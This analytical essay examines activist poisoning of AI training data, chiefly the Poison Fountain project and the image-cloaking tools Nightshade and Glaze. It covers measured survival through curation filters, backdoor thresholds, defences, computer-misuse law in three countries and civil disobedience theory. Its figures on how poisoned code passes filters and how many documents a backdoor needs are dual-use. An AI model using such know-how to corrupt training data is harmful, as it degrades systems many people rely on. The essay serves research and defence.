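Sources disagree about the name and start date of the project's Reddit group. Gray, writing for the trade magazine AdNews in August 2026, called it r/poison and reported that it had 46,000 followers and started in January. Zhang and colleagues, who obtained its posts from public archives, call it r/PoisonFountain and report that the project's developer created it in February.

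Gray is probably describing the same group as Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for communities that oppose AI, using phrases such as "poison AI", and their list of 74 candidates does not include r/poison. Their name and date for the group are more reliable than Gray's because they worked from the group's own posts. The press began writing about Poison Fountain in January, which may explain the earlier date.

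The follower count is harder to check, because Zhang and colleagues counted posts rather than followers and stopped collecting in mid-June, two months before Gray's article. It may be correct, but it is a poor measure of how many people poison anything. By mid-June the group had 306 posts. The developer wrote 156 of the 291 with a known author, and everyone else wrote the other 135 over about four months. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a handful of developers keep this kind of poisoning going by running a service that others can use, and that most other people who take part only publicise the service, talk about it or express doubts.

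The rest of Reddit gives a similar impression. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts of all kinds from 25 communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They classed only 151 as data poisoning, which was 4.6% of the posts about actions against AI. Of the 151, 59 came from r/PoisonFountain, and many only discussed a tool. Of 45 threads about Poison Fountain, 12 contained a claim that someone had used it.

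These counts exclude other platforms and anyone who poisons data without announcing it. They also do not show whether ordinary people are able to poison data, since few people may choose to do it even if it is easy. But they contain no evidence of the mass participation that might make up for the small effect of each person's contribution.

### From the web page to the training data

A poisoned page matters only if a crawler collects it, the developer's filters keep it, and the model learns something harmful from it. Zhang and colleagues studied the first two steps.

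They first checked whether Poison Fountain's output was defective. They collected 2,000 documents in August 2026, and three researchers read a sample of 322, looking for false facts, broken logic, and misused or nonexistent programming functions. They found at least one such defect in 219 documents, or 68.0%. (The paper's summary gives 66.5%, which is the figure for code alone.) Many of the errors were small. One document mentioned a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros, and another mentioned a version of the programming language Python that nobody had released. The researchers found nothing wrong in almost a third of the documents, so these are unlikely to do a model much harm.

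Zhang and colleagues then tested whether data curation, the filtering and de-duplication that developers apply before training, would remove the bad documents. They ran the code through a public set of filters designed for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They also barely changed the proportion of defective code. Of the code that the researchers had read, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. This is the paper's best result for the poisoners, but it applies only if someone also puts the code in public repositories. StarCoder2's filters work on files from such repositories, whereas Poison Fountain offers its code to crawlers on the web.

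Text did less well, and how much got through depended heavily on the filters. Three public pipelines (sequences of filters) kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. The pipeline that kept 0.1% also kept only 0.2% of ordinary web pages. It rejected nearly everything, true or false, so its low figure doesn't show a successful defence.

Very little of the material had reached the archive that supplies these text pipelines. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's monthly collections from January to June 2026 and found 14 captures of Poison Fountain's output. Ten were code and four were text, and all came from the developer's own service. The researchers also searched the archive for one website that had set up Poison Fountain independently, but found no record of it. If the text filters treated the four text pages as they treated the larger sample, between zero and two would survive.

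Still, material of this kind can get through. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, and found one page from a crawler tarpit called Nepenthes. The Common Crawl collections they searched contained 36 captures from the same site, so most of its pages did not reach FineWeb. FineWeb's data stops at June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so it cannot show whether the newer project's output has entered anyone's training data.

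Tanner, Vered and Cadman acknowledge two larger gaps in their paper. They did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so they have no evidence about whether it would make a model worse. They also tested only public pipelines. AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect, and their filters may be better or worse than the public ones. The public pipelines kept anywhere from 0.1% to 50.8% of the same text, so they are a weak basis for guessing what a company's filters would keep.

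### Why 14 pages and 250 documents are not comparable

Comparing the 14 captures with the 250 documents doesn't help in judging Poison Fountain's prospects. The project had about 6% of that number by June 2026, and at the same rate of 14 pages every six months, it would reach 250 after about nine years, but neither figure is a useful measure of its chance of success.

The 250 documents in the backdoor study all trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Poison Fountain's documents contain unrelated errors. None of the defects that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand appeared more than once in the 2,000 documents they collected. A model trained on 250 of these documents would be exposed to hundreds of different mistakes and, on most subjects, to much more correct material. It might still pick up a general tendency to write faulty code, but that would probably depend on the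 proportion of faulty code to sound code, and the backdoor study does not address this.

The two numbers also come from different stages, since the 250 documents were certainly in the training data and the 14 pages were in one public archive, before any filtering. An AI company's own crawler may have visited Poison Fountain far more often than Common Crawl's did, and participating websites are hard to trace because every document is new. Some company's data might contain thousands of these pages, or none. Having more or fewer than 250 would not show whether the project had succeeded.

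The Nightshade experiments are a closer comparison for a decline in general quality, although they concerned pictures. In the test that made an image generator worse at everything, a fifth of the new pictures were poisoned. A fifth of the 260 billion tokens in the largest backdoor experiment would be 52 billion tokens, or about 31 million documents of the length used there. Language models might need far less poison, since text differs from pictures and nobody has looked for the threshold. But the gap between 31 million documents and the 250 used for a backdoor suggests that the amount needed depends heavily on the poisoner's aim.

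### Curation as a defence

Developers' standard filters offer little protection against poisoning because they mostly check whether a page looks like good text or code, not whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on three published poisoning attacks that other researchers had shown to work. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals.

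Developers can also run code to see whether it works, check whether the functions it refers to exist, and compare factual claims with reliable sources. Such checks are expensive across billions of pages, and language models cannot yet do all of them dependably. When Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human readers, the best model agreed with the humans about 80% of the time on whether a document was defective. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, so these results may understate what a leading company could do.

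An easier defence is to exclude the source. The captured pages all came from addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers watch for such announcements. A protest movement needs publicity to attract website owners, but AI companies can use the same publicity to learn which pages to avoid.

Timing also helps the developer. Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. A company whose new model turns out worse than the old one can keep selling the old one while it looks for the cause. Poisoning may still raise the company's costs, because extra checking takes money and staff, and the company might decide that data from willing suppliers is cheaper. Nightshade's makers hoped for this effect, which does not require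 any poison to reach a model. It is probably the most realistic way for activists to succeed, but nobody has measured whether Poison Fountain has raised any company's costs.

### How long image cloaking lasts

Timing is an even greater problem for artists, because they cannot alter copies of a cloaked picture that other people have already saved, while an imitator can wait for a better way to remove the cloak. Glaze's makers had reported good results against attempts to defeat the cloak, but Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) later found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple processing such as upscaling, which enlarges a picture and redraws its fine detail, weakened this kind of protection. An imitator with ordinary image software may therefore be able to undo much of the protection.

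This research was about the imitation of artists, so it applies more directly to Glaze than to Nightshade, which targets the base model. A developer who wanted to remove Nightshade's alterations would have to process a very large number of pictures or find the poisoned ones first, but would also have more money and expertise than most imitators.

Zhang and colleagues provide more recent but weaker evidence. In Reddit communities that favour AI or include both sides, they found 31 posts dated up to June 2026 that mentioned removing cloaks, getting around them or training on cloaked images. Fourteen of these reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the cloak failed. One user claimed that new image models learn from cloaked pictures without trouble. These are users' reports rather than controlled experiments, and 31 posts do not suggest a large effort to defeat the tools.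 Scepticism about the tools was nevertheless widespread, appearing in 78% of the threads about Glaze and 77% of those about Nightshade, although about 64% of the threads about each tool also contained a claim that it worked.

Image cloaking remains the best-supported form of poisoning for an individual. Controlled tests have shown that it has an effect, and no one has shown this for Poison Fountain. But the protection is temporary, and users may not know when it has stopped working. The same is probably true of Silverer. Someone who fails to make a deepfake from a protected photograph today can keep the photograph and try again with newer software.

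## The law on poisoning by individuals

Tanner, Vered and Cadman discuss the law in five sentences of the text republished by Stuff. They write that legal duties concerning poisoning often fall on developers, that the position of individual users is "less clear", that poisoning may be a crime under American or British computer misuse law, and that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. Each statement is roughly correct, but together they suggest that poisoning has a single, unsettled legal status, when its legality depends on what the person does. Corrupting an employer's data is almost certainly a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, while cloaking one's own pictures is probably lawful in all three. Lawful poisoning cannot be civil disobedience in the sense that the article takes from Rawls.

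### The EU rule on poisoning

The only rule specifically about poisoning that the article cites is Article 15(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. The companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name must make them resistant to outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data. The Act sets no penalty for the person who does the poisoning. Whether that person commits a crime in France or Germany depends on those countries' own laws on computer crime.

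Nobody had to comply with Article 15(5) yet when the paper appeared in April 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start that August, but the EU postponed them in July. The National Law Review reported the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

Article 15(5) also does not apply directly to the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are the main target of activists. Since August 2025 the providers of these models have had to document their training data, including where it came from and how they selected it. Providers of the most powerful models must also give them adequate cybersecurity. The law does not name poisoning in either duty, although adequate cybersecurity could include defending against it. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose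 model will have to meet Article 15(5) for the tool.

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against firms whose AI systems are too easy to trick. They thought releasing such a system could be as irresponsible as neglecting ordinary computer security. A developer can be at fault for training a model on poisoned data even if the poisoner has also committed a crime.

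### The United States

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, whose current text is GovInfo's *18 U.S.C. § 1030*. Most of its offences involve getting into a computer without permission, but the one that best fits poisoning, section 1030(a)(5)(A), covers damage to a computer, which a person can cause without getting into one.

The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model instruction for juries in the western states, lists the elements of the offence. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly caused information, code, a program or a command to travel to a computer, and thereby damaged data or a system intentionally and without authorisation. The computer must also be "protected", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

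Transmission is probably the easiest element to prove against someone who runs a website. When a crawler requests a page, the owner's server sends it, and the page is information. Courts have read this element broadly. Calo and colleagues describe a case in which a man jammed a police radio system, and the court treated his radio signal as a transmission.

Damage is harder to prove. Congress defined it as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a system, a program, data or other information. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues concluded that poisoning very likely meets this definition. They called it a prima facie violation, meaning that a court would find a violation unless the defendant had a good answer.

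However, they assumed a paid service that retrains its model on feedback from the customers who query it. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to post racist messages within 24 hours of its release. Such a customer sends material straight into the company's system, whereas someone who publishes a false web page does not, and can argue that the company's copy of the page is accurate. On this view, the poisoner never impaired a sound model, because the company built a poor one from the data it chose. A prosecutor would reply that the false page made the whole collection of data less fit for its purpose. The statutory definition is broad enough to allow either reading.

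Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that tricking a trained model with a misleading input, by contrast, was unlikely to count as damage, because the model gives a wrong answer but is not changed. The same reasoning would probably protect someone whose page misleads a chatbot that retrieves it, as in the hot-dog hoax.

The intent requirement protects many people who put false material online. A novelist, a satirist or a careless blogger may well make a model less accurate without meaning to damage it. An activist who announces that aim gives prosecutors evidence of intent.

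The maximum sentence for a first offence is usually ten years if the damage causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year or affects ten or more protected computers, and one year if it causes none of the serious harms that Congress listed. Losses include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, so a company that had to search its training data or retrain a large model would quickly pass $5,000. Most poisoned pages probably never reach a model, but attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so that failure would not necessarily protect the person who published them.

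### What *Van Buren* settled

*Van Buren v. United States* is the Supreme Court's best-known decision on the CFAA, but it concerned a different offence. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under section 1030(a)(2), which punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access.

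The US Supreme Court ruled in Van Buren's favour by six votes to three on 3 June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from off-limits areas of a computer, such as particular files or databases. A person who is allowed to see information does not exceed authorised access by looking at it for a bad reason.

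The decision helps poisoners a little. Some appeals courts had treated breaking a website's rules as a way of exceeding authorised access, so Siva Kumar and colleagues listed poisoning as a possible violation of section 1030(a)(2) in those courts' regions. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading, which it did. Section 1030(a)(2) also requires obtaining information, which poisoners rarely do. But the decision did not interpret "damage without authorization" in section 1030(a)(5)(A), and that section remains the main risk.

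The court also left open what makes part of a computer off-limits. In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, described the court's test as whether a gate is up or down. A password clearly puts a gate down. According to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, it is still uncertain whether terms of service or a letter telling someone to stay away can do the same.

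### The United Kingdom

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers more than the American offence. A person commits it by doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, and either intending to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data or being reckless about doing so. The prosecution does not have to prove that any damage occurred or that the defendant had a particular computer or program in mind, so the offence can cover someone who hopes to spoil whichever model is trained on a page. The maximum sentence is ten years.

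The British term "reliability" describes what poisoning does to training data better than the American term "integrity" does. British law also covers recklessness, which removes one of the artist's best defences. An artist who uses Nightshade only to protect her pictures, but knows that they may damage a model, may lack the intention that American law requires and still be reckless under British law.

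The British offence therefore depends mostly on authorisation. Under section 17(8), an act is unauthorised if the person doing it is not responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is. A website's owner is responsible for their own server and may put almost anything on it. But doing an act includes causing one to be done, so a prosecutor could argue that the owner caused the crawler to store poisoned data on the AI company's computers without the company's consent.

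An older English case supports the prosecutor. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had bombarded his former employer with emails. He argued that anyone with an email address consents to receiving emails. The High Court agreed that people usually do, but held that this consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a company that sends out a crawler may consent to collecting the web's ordinary errors without consenting to pages written to damage its model. The analogy is imperfect because Lennon sent the emails to his former employer, whereas a crawler fetches the page.

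The makers of poisoning tools face a separate risk. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit an offence under section 3. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. This would apply to the makers of Nightshade or Poison Fountain only if using their tools is itself a crime, so their legal position is as uncertain as their users'. British law can also apply to someone in Leeds who poisons the data of a company in California, because it is enough that the person was in the country at the time.

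### Australia

The article does not discuss Australian law, although all three authors work in Melbourne. The nearest offence is section 477.2 of the Criminal Code, a schedule to the *Criminal Code Act 1995*. It applies to anyone who causes an unauthorised modification of data held in a computer, knows that the modification is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it will impair the reliability, security or operation of data. Again, the maximum sentence is ten years and the offence does not require actual impairment.

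Parliament added these offences in 2001 and drafted them to cover new technology, according to AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*. The Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Computer Offences*, an appendix to a committee report, uses the label "malware infections", the sort of conduct people usually associate with section 477.2. But the section's wording may cover more. Kieran Tranter, then a law professor at Queensland University of Technology, said in Science Times' *Hackers Tricked a Tesla* (2019) that the code potentially prohibits affecting a system's inputs as well as changing its software. He thought Australian law was a little better prepared for such conduct than American law.

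Several definitions support his view. Adding to data counts as modifying it, so putting a poisoned page into a training set could qualify. A person can cause the change indirectly, through the operation of a computer, and it is enough that their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the poisoner modified the company's data through the company's crawler.

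The poisoner has a good argument that the modification was not "unauthorised". A modification is unauthorised only if the person who causes it is not entitled to do so, and an ulterior purpose alone does not make it unauthorised. If a site owner is entitled to let crawlers copy a page, the owner's hope that the copy will harm a model does not make the copying unauthorised. The prosecutor would have to show that the owner was never entitled to add such material to the company's data, whatever the motive.

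Australia also punishes people who prepare poisoned data. Under section 478.4, someone who produces or supplies data intending it for use in an offence under section 477.2 can go to prison for up to three years, even if that offence turns out to be impossible. This could affect people who write poison for others to publish.

### Authorisation when the crawler does the copying

In all three countries, the hardest case is the person who publishes false material on their own website and waits for an AI company to collect it. They haven't guessed a password or entered anyone else's computer. The company used its crawler to copy the page and decided to train on the copy.

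One argument for liability is that hackers do not always enter a computer either. Someone who puts a virus on their own website waits for visitors to download it, and few people would call that lawful just because the visitors came by choice. Flooding a system with traffic is a crime even though the attacker stays outside it. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), an American appeals court accepted that flooding a company with phone calls and emails could amount to damage under the CFAA. The defendant was a labour union in a dispute with the company, which suggests that the statute can apply to acts of protest. And since section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires only that the damage was unauthorised, not the access, a prosecutor can point out that no company authorises anyone to damage its models.

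The defendant can argue against liability on the ground that a false sentence, unlike a virus, doesn't make a visitor's computer do things its owner never chose. The sentence does nothing until a developer trains on it, and then the computer does exactly what the developer instructed. The defendant can add that the developer could have checked the page, paid for better data or not used the page.

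Calo and colleagues discussed a similar hypothetical case. A start-up invites internet users to rate examples of behaviour as risky or cautious, and trains a model on the answers to judge who should get credit. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarding and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and fails to repay it. The teenagers may have planted a hidden flaw in the system, as a hacker would. Or they may only have followed the company's rules, like the gambler in *United States v. Kane* who found that a poker machine paid out when he pressed its buttons in a certain order. The court in that case refused to apply the CFAA. Calo and colleagues concluded that the law on such tricks was unclear.

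A website owner is in some ways in a better position than the teenagers, who sent their false ratings to the company, because the owner sent nothing until the company's crawler requested it. Recent cases on scraping give this point some support. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) recounts how the data company hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles despite LinkedIn's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the CFAA did not apply. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 2024 ruling that allowed the company Bright Data to scrape pages visible without logging in. If a crawler needs no permission to copy a public page, its operator has little ground to complain that the page was not written for its benefit.

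But the owner of a page is not necessarily free to poison it just because others are free to copy it. Courts have long held landowners liable for injuries caused by spring guns, even when the injured person was trespassing. Those rulings concern physical injury, so they are only weak evidence of how a court would treat a company's loss from bad data.

The defendant's position is probably strongest when human visitors see the same material as the crawler and a notice warns developers not to use it. A company that ignores such a notice can hardly claim it did not consent to the risk, so the notices that CoProtector puts in protected repositories help legally as well as morally. The position is weakest when the owner serves the material only to crawlers and intends only to cause damage.

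### Contract and other civil claims

The article's argument about terms of service is stronger, but only for people who have agreed to them. Siva Kumar and colleagues based their analysis on terms like Google's, which forbid customers to interfere with or disrupt the service. Someone who deliberately feeds rubbish to a chatbot through their account would probably break such a rule. The owner of an independent website may never have had an account, and an AI company's terms do not bind people who have not accepted them.

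Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. The company could close the account or sue, but to win damages it would usually have to prove a recoverable loss. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites an American ruling that the social media company X could recover neither direct nor special damages for a research organisation's alleged breach of its terms. The loss caused by one user's contribution to a very large training set would be even harder to value.

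The CFAA also lets people who suffer damage or loss sue for compensation, normally within two years, if the violation caused one of several listed harms, such as a loss of at least $5,000. Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. Website owners have used it against scrapers since courts limited the CFAA. An AI company could try it against a poisoner, but would have to explain how the poisoner interfered with its computers by answering a request from its own crawler.

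Liability for defamation depends on the content of the poison rather than its effect on the model. Someone who invents a damaging story about a real person may be liable to that person as soon as others read it. The harm could be much greater if a chatbot repeats the story to thousands of people. Poison Fountain's invented baseball team can't be defamed because it doesn't exist.

### An artist who cloaks her own pictures

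An artist who puts Glaze on her paintings and posts them on her own website is probably acting lawfully in all three countries. She alters only her own work, and visitors still see the pictures they came for. She is trying to stop a model from learning her style, which is hard to describe as damaging a computer. British and Australian prosecutors would also have to prove that she knew her act was unauthorised, and most artists would sincerely believe that they may do as they like with their own pictures. Silverer's users are even safer in practice because the police encourage them.

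Using Nightshade is a little riskier because it is meant to make models worse. Someone who uses it can answer that the damage happens only if a company takes her pictures. Courts have not reached a general answer on whether copyright law allows the company to take them. She probably does not need to win that point, since she has the right to alter her own pictures either way.

Calo and colleagues give courts another reason to be careful. They compare putting stickers on a stop sign, so that a driverless car misreads it, with wearing make-up that defeats facial recognition. Both trick a machine by similar means, but most people would want to punish only the first. A ruling that treats every misleading input as hacking would also cover the make-up. It might also apply to an artist whose pictures never reached a model, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes attempts.

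### A site owner who serves corrupted code to crawlers

Someone who joins Poison Fountain is in a much less certain legal position. The code is on the owner's site, and a crawler has to request it. But the owner has hidden it where people are unlikely to look, and means it to do harm. The project's stated aim of damaging AI systems would help prove intent in an American court, and would make it hard for a British or Australian defendant to deny being at least reckless.

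The outcome would then depend on authorisation, and a court in any of the three countries could reasonably decide either way. The defendant probably has a better chance in Australia, because of the rule about ulterior purposes, than in England, because of *Lennon*. The owner's instructions to crawlers would matter a good deal. An owner who had used robots.txt to exclude them could argue that only a company that ignored the instruction was at risk, but an owner who had invited them in could not.

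Protesting openly could make a conviction easier. To be convicted in Britain or Australia, the defendant must have known that the act was unauthorised. An activist who publicly declares that she is breaking the law has largely admitted this, while one who believes that poisoning is legal may have a defence.

### A user who vandalises Wikipedia

A false edit to Wikipedia leaves less doubt about whose computer is involved. The user changes data on the servers of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the encyclopedia, and immediately makes that data less reliable. Any offence against the foundation is complete before an AI company copies the page.

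The user's best argument is that Wikipedia invites everyone to edit it, but its terms of use forbid posting false material with intent to deceive. An English court could follow *Lennon* and hold that the foundation consents only to edits made in good faith. In Australia, the user could argue that everyone is entitled to change the text and that a bad purpose does not alter this. In the United States, much would depend on whether written rules alone can make an edit unauthorised.

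A single false edit could therefore be a crime, though volunteers usually reverse it and block the user. Returning after a block is more serious. Calo and colleagues describe a case in which Facebook told a man to stop sending automated messages through its site, and the Ninth Circuit held that he violated the CFAA by continuing. *Van Buren* has made the effect of such warnings less certain, but evading a technical block is much more like getting around a gate.

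### An employee who corrupts a company's data

An employee who secretly corrupts an AI company's training data is the most likely of the four to go to prison. Her employer has given her access, and after *Van Buren* she probably does not exceed it merely by using it for a bad purpose. This would not help her much, because section 1030(a)(5)(A) concerns damage and applies to insiders as well as outsiders. Her permission to work on a data set does not cover ruining it, so if she sends a command that replaces good records with false ones, she meets each element of the American offence.

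The British offence fits almost as well, since only the company can consent to changes to its data and it has not consented to these. In Australia she might argue that changing the data was her job and that her purpose was irrelevant. The company would reply that it had entitled her to improve the data, not to corrupt it, and a court would probably agree. She would also have broken her employment contract, and the company could dismiss her and sue for its losses.

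The employee's act is illegal, as Rawls's definition of civil disobedience requires, but it least resembles the poisoning by ordinary citizens that the article describes. The artist's case is the easiest to sympathise with, but the artist probably breaks no law and so does not need civil disobedience as a defence.

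## Civil disobedience and whether poisoning fits it

Rosa Parks, the article's example of civil disobedience, broke the law in front of other passengers and stayed in her seat until the police came. Most poisoners hide what they do, and many also hide their identities. Philosophers disagree about how much openness civil disobedience requires, so whether poisoning qualifies depends partly on the definition.

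### Rawls's definition

The article quotes John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher's main work, which also contains the best-known definition of civil disobedience. In sections 55 to 59, reprinted online as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defined it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change a law or government policy. He intended the definition for citizens who accept the constitution of a democracy that is nearly just but still permits some serious injustices.

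Civil disobedience must break the law, though protesters may be unsure whether their act does, and a court may eventually side with them. Unlike people who are only bringing a test case, they would continue even if the court ruled against them. This makes it easier to count poisoning as civil disobedience, since its legality is often uncertain. Someone who serves corrupted code to crawlers and intends to continue whatever the courts decide could meet the lawbreaking condition before any court has ruled.

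The act must also be public. Protesters appeal to principles of justice that citizens share, and they act "openly with fair notice". Rawls compared civil disobedience to public speech, and he required nonviolence partly because injuring people makes the protesters' message harder to understand. He thought protesters may warn the majority but should not threaten it.

A conscientious protester is sincere and serious. The act is political because the protester addresses the majority, which holds power, and justifies the act by principles of justice. Religion or personal morality may support the same conclusion, but neither they nor self-interest can replace those principles.

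Finally, protesters show fidelity to law, or respect for the legal system as a whole, by acting openly and peacefully and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls thought they had to accept the consequences because it is hard to convince others that they broke the law for reasons of conscience.

Tanner, Vered and Cadman quote from a later passage, where Rawls explains what civil disobedience does for a democracy. He called it "one of the stabilizing devices of a constitutional system" and, in a parenthesis that the article leaves out, said the same of conscientious refusal. He used that term for disobeying a direct legal order without trying to persuade the majority, as when a pacifist refuses to join the army. Nobody is under a legal order to supply AI companies with training data, so poisoning is not conscientious refusal in this sense, and the omission makes little difference.

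In the next two sentences, Rawls wrote that civil disobedience, used with restraint and good judgement, strengthens just institutions by resisting injustice within the limits of fidelity to law. It makes a society more stable because it gives the majority a chance to notice an injustice and correct it. A corrupted file that nobody hears about gives the majority no such chance, so the quotation supports open protest against AI companies but not secret poisoning.

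### Rosa Parks and the Montgomery bus boycott

Parks was already sitting behind the white section when she refused to move, although the text that Stuff republished says her "refusal to sit at the back of a bus" led to a 13-month boycott. The National Archives' *An Act of Courage, The Arrest Records of Rosa Parks* explains that the front ten seats on buses in Montgomery, Alabama, were always for white passengers, and that Parks was in the first row behind them. On 1 December 1955 the bus filled up, and the driver told her and the three other Black passengers in her row to give their seats to white passengers. The other three eventually moved, but Parks stayed, arguing that her seat was not one of the reserved ones. City law was unclear about whether the driver could move the line between the sections, but the police report, reproduced in Historical Thinking Matters' *Police Report* (1955),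 repeats his complaint that she was in "the white section".

The police arrested Parks and charged her with refusing to obey the driver. The court fined her $10 plus $4 in costs, according to the National Archives' *Police Report on Arrest of Rosa Parks* (1955), and her lawyer appealed. A museum curator told Smithsonian Magazine's *Document Deep Dive* that the authorities treated the case as "exactly what it was", a typical misdemeanour.

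The boycott had been in preparation for some time. The King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott* says the Women's Political Council, a group of Black professionals, asked the mayor in March 1954 for better treatment on the buses. Two months later its president wrote to warn him that local organisations were discussing a boycott. Police arrested two Black teenagers, Claudette Colvin and Mary Louise Smith, for similar defiance in 1955, but only Parks's arrest set off a mass protest. On 5 December, 90% of Montgomery's Black residents stayed off the buses. Three days later the organisers, led by Martin Luther King, issued a public list of demands. The city responded by indicting more than 80 of the leaders under a 1921 law against conspiracies to interfere with lawful business, and a court ordered King to pay $500 or spend 386 days in jail.

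A separate federal lawsuit, *Browder v. Gayle*, ended segregation on the buses. Four other Black women, including Colvin and Smith, brought it to challenge the segregation laws. Their lawyer left Parks out so that the judges would decide only whether the laws were constitutional, as the King Institute's *Browder v. Gayle, 352 U.S. 903* recounts. The women won by two votes to one in June 1956, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November. The boycott continued for 381 days, until the Supreme Court's order reached Montgomery on 20 December.

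Parks fits most of Rawls's definition. Everyone on the bus could see what she was doing, she used no force, and she went with the police. Her appeal does not count against her, because accepting the legal consequences need not mean agreeing with them. But there is no sign that she gave notice. If "fair notice" means warning the authorities beforehand, one of the most famous examples of civil disobedience does not meet the definition, which suggests that this part of it is too strict.

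The boycott is harder to classify as civil disobedience, because most of the tens of thousands of people the article mentions just stopped taking the bus, which is ordinarily lawful. The organisers were the people most clearly accused of breaking a law, and they had acted under their own names. Montgomery therefore combined one open refusal, a mostly lawful boycott and a lawsuit. The article presents poisoning as a modern version of such actions, but none of them resembled secretly damaging the buses.

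### Direct and indirect disobedience

Parks's disobedience was direct, meaning she broke the rule she objected to. In indirect disobedience, people break a law they don't object to in order to protest something else, as when opponents of a war occupy a government building. Rawls accepted both kinds. He pointed out that someone who objects to a harsh law against treason should not have to commit treason, and that citizens often have no way to disobey a foreign policy directly.

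Poisoning would nearly always be indirect civil disobedience, in which activists break a law other than the one they oppose. Activists who break computer misuse laws usually object instead to the law letting companies take people's work or replace their jobs, and nobody can disobey a law that only gives permission to someone else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Civil Disobedience*, the philosophers Delmas and Brownlee give a similar example. Black Lives Matter activists cannot directly disobey police brutality, so any law they break in protest has to be some other law.

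This is not in itself an objection to poisoning, but indirect disobedience usually needs more explanation, because the law broken doesn't show what the protest is about. A poisoner who says nothing leaves out that explanation. Anyone who saw Parks in her seat could work out her complaint, but someone who finds a nonexistent programming function in a model's output cannot work out that the poisoner objected to the treatment of illustrators.

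### Where poisoning departs from the definition

Nonviolence is one of the easier tests for poisoning to pass, since nobody uses force against anyone. But poisoning aims to damage a product, and Rawls did not say whether property damage counts as violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three positions. Many scholars rule out any damage. Others permit minor damage that clearly relates to the message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Delmas and some others treat property damage as neither violent nor nonviolent, and judge it separately. Poisoned training data clearly relates to a complaint about training data, but whether the damage is minor depends on how well the poison works and how many people rely on the model.

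Rawls's rule against threats is a bigger problem, because Nightshade, for example, is meant to pressure developers rather than persuade them. But a strict ban on pressure would also exclude much of the civil rights movement. The Montgomery boycott deprived the bus company of passengers, and King later wrote that appeals to conscience had to go together with "some form of constructive coercive power". Anyone who disqualifies poisoning solely because it uses pressure would therefore have to disqualify King's campaigns too.

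Activists usually target companies rather than the government, but this matters little to whether poisoning counts as civil disobedience. Rawls wrote only that civil disobedience "usually" aims at law or policy, and later scholars have included protests against banks, health insurers and private universities. The article's complaint is also partly about the state.

The more serious difficulty is that poisoning does not appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Anyone walking past can see a sit-in, but a page that its owner has hidden from human visitors may be read only by a crawler. If the poison works, people will notice errors in the model's answers, but AI systems already make many errors for other reasons, so even the company may not know that it has been the target of a protest. The public can learn of the protest only if the poisoner announces it separately.

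Announcing that data has been poisoned may stop the poison from working. The encyclopedia distinguishes several things that philosophers mean by publicity, including acting in the open, giving one's name, warning the authorities and taking responsibility. Each of these can help a developer find and remove the poison. Critics of Rawls raised a similar objection long before AI. If anti-nuclear activists announce that they are about to enter a military base, the guards will stop them at the fence.

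The comparison helps the case for poisoning only a little. The activists at the base need secrecy until they are inside, and then they want as many people as possible to see them. A poisoner needs secrecy until the developer has collected the page, filtered the data and trained the model, which may take months. Disclosure remains risky even then, because the developer can remove the page before training the next model.

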